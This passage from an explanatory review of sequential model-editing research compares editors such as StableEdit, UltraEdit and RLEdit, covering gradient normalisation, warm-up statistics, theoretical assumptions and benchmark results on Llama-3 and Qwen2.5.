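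The step size explains why. The largest eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance were typically between 0.0001 and 0.000001, so the gradients' standard deviation was at most about 0.01 to 0.001 in any direction. Normalisation therefore makes the gradients at least 100 to 1,000 times as large. Removing normalisation without increasing γ shrinks the updates by the same factor. To test whether normalisation prevents collapse, the researchers would need to choose a new step size for the version without it.

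Normalisation doesn't guarantee stability either. MEND and MALMEN, two older editors that also normalise gradients, failed on most of the same long streams. The researchers attribute this to the editors' networks, which were trained on a fixed model and can't cope with weights that keep changing.

### Why early edits help later ones

With UltraEdit and RLEdit, later edits worked better on a model that had already received the earlier ones than on an unedited model. Researchers found this by making 20,000 edits in 200 updates, then repeating only the second half of the stream on an unedited model. If each edit did some damage, the later edits should have worked better on the unedited model.

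According to the paper, early edits supply data for the running statistics. StableEdit therefore makes 2,000 warm-up edits before a standard run and 20,000 before a very long one. Results were better when the warm-up was larger or came earlier in the stream.

A further experiment isolated the effect of the statistics from that of the weight changes by using 100 examples to initialise the mean and covariance without editing the model. The scores differed from full StableEdit's by an average of 0.52 points. Early edits therefore seem to help mainly by supplying these statistics, and most of that benefit is available from very few examples.

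The statistics don't even have to come from similar facts. Warming up on medical facts instead of facts from the target dataset changed the scores by an average of 0.43 points. In another run, StableEdit made 20,000 edits from one dataset and then switched abruptly to 400 edits from zsRE. It still had 89.5 per cent success on the new facts, compared with 93.3 without the switch. These results support StableEdit as a practical method, but they fit poorly with the theory that stability depends on tracking the gradients accurately.

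### Does the drift decay?

The theory also assumes that the change in the gradients' true mean and covariance from one update to the next shrinks faster than 1/t as editing continues. Changes that shrink this quickly add up to a finite total, even over an endless stream of edits.

*More Edits, More Stable* doesn't derive this assumption from how the editor works. It proves that the change in the gradients is at most proportional to the size of the update, and that the average update size stays below a fixed limit, but these results allow the gradients to keep changing at the same rate forever. The second result also can't justify the assumption because its proof relies on it.

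Without that assumption, the running mean can lag behind a steadily changing value, as with any filter without forgetting. A forgetting factor would help it keep up but could bring back windup. If gradients stopped having a component in some direction, the estimated variance in that direction would shrink towards zero, and whitening would greatly magnify the next gradient that had one.

As evidence for the assumption, the researchers plotted how much the running mean and covariance changed at each update, and both changes shrank quickly. But a running average changes less and less as it accumulates data, whether or not the true value has settled. If the true mean alternated between 1 and −1, it would change by 2 at every update, but after 100 updates the running mean would change by only about 0.01. A better test would recalculate the gradients for one fixed set of facts at intervals during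 the run.

Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee for the covariance is weak because part of its error bound never shrinks. With 4,096 entries per gradient and 100 edits per update, that part is more than 41 times the largest true eigenvalue, so an estimate of zero would also satisfy the bound. Whitening divides by the covariance, so the relative error matters. The researchers consider the error small because the eigenvalues are small, but that describes only its absolute size.

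### Hundreds of thousands of edits

The experimental results are much stronger than the theory. These are success rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 20,000 edits in batches of 100. UltraEditBench is a collection of facts from Wikidata, and FEVER asks whether statements are true:

| Editor | zsRE | FEVER | UltraEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 36.8 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
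| RLEdit | 91.1 | 91.4 | 83.4 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 95.4 | 85.7 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 97.9 | 88.9 |

The FEVER results are the clearest evidence that the models stored individual facts. Editing studies usually assign FEVER's true-or-false labels at random, so a model that learned only the answer format would score about 50 per cent. The comparison with AlphaEdit is less clear because the two methods edit different layers. On zsRE, StableEdit edits seven layers spread between 11 and 30, whereas AlphaEdit usually edits layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3.

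The researchers then made 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit in about 5,000 updates. StableEdit had 72.4 per cent success on Llama-3 and 69.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 69.0 and 62.7 for UltraEdit. On UltraEditBench, all three normalising editors remained stable up to two million edits, or 20,000 updates.

These edit counts far exceed 14,336, the number of arbitrary output vectors that one edited matrix in Llama-3 can match exactly. But an edit only has to rank the right token first, which is much easier than matching a whole output vector, and these editors spread facts over several layers.

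The locality scores are harder to interpret. Llama-3's score rose from 38.9 per cent before editing to 53.8 per cent after 500,000 edits with StableEdit, whereas an editor that changed only the targeted facts would have left it the same. The model may have learned the style of answer that the benchmark expects, which would also raise the success scores on WikiBigEdit and UltraEditBench. After 30,000 edits, the normalising editors had largely kept the model's original performance on tests of general ability, but those tests stop there and don't cover 500,000 or two million edits.

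Some of the early fall in the condition number of StableEdit's gradient covariance comes from having more data. Even if gradients varied equally in all 4,096 directions, the condition number would be about 7 with 20,000 samples and about 1.4 with 500,000. On Qwen2.5, the condition number rose temporarily around 400,000 edits. UltraEdit's performance dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits, while StableEdit's stayed much steadier.

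### The same safeguards with single edits

Batches of 100 mean far fewer updates, so these results don't show how normalisation copes with one fact at a time. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* compares several safeguards on long streams of single edits. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Editor | Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | Llama-3-8B, zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE |
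|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 1.0 | 51.3 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 49.9 | 0.0 | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 22.3 | 84.6 | 97.3 |
| UltraEdit | 60.1 | 77.6 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| RLEdit | 65.4 | 81.6 | 75.5 | 93.8 |
| Anchored targets | 98.0 | 93.2 | 90.4 | 96.8 |

Anchoring did best on Llama-3 by a wide margin. On Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit without any extra safeguard matched anchoring on zsRE, which again suggests that Qwen2.5 is easier to edit. RECT was no better than MEMIT, consistent with the small benefit Liu and colleagues found for such corrections. UltraEdit's success, generality and locality figures on zsRE are identical for Qwen2.5 and GPT-J to two decimal places, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

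The results for RLEdit conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who measured zero success on both datasets after 6,000 single edits to Llama-3. They suggest that RLEdit fails because it considers editing history only while training its network. But in the HiEdit experiments, RLEdit still scored 80.5 per cent after 8,000 single zsRE edits to the same family of models, close to the 81.6 per cent in the table. Two of the three studies therefore found that RLEdit survives long runs of single edits. Differences in how its network was trained in advance could explain why Liu and colleagues found otherwise.
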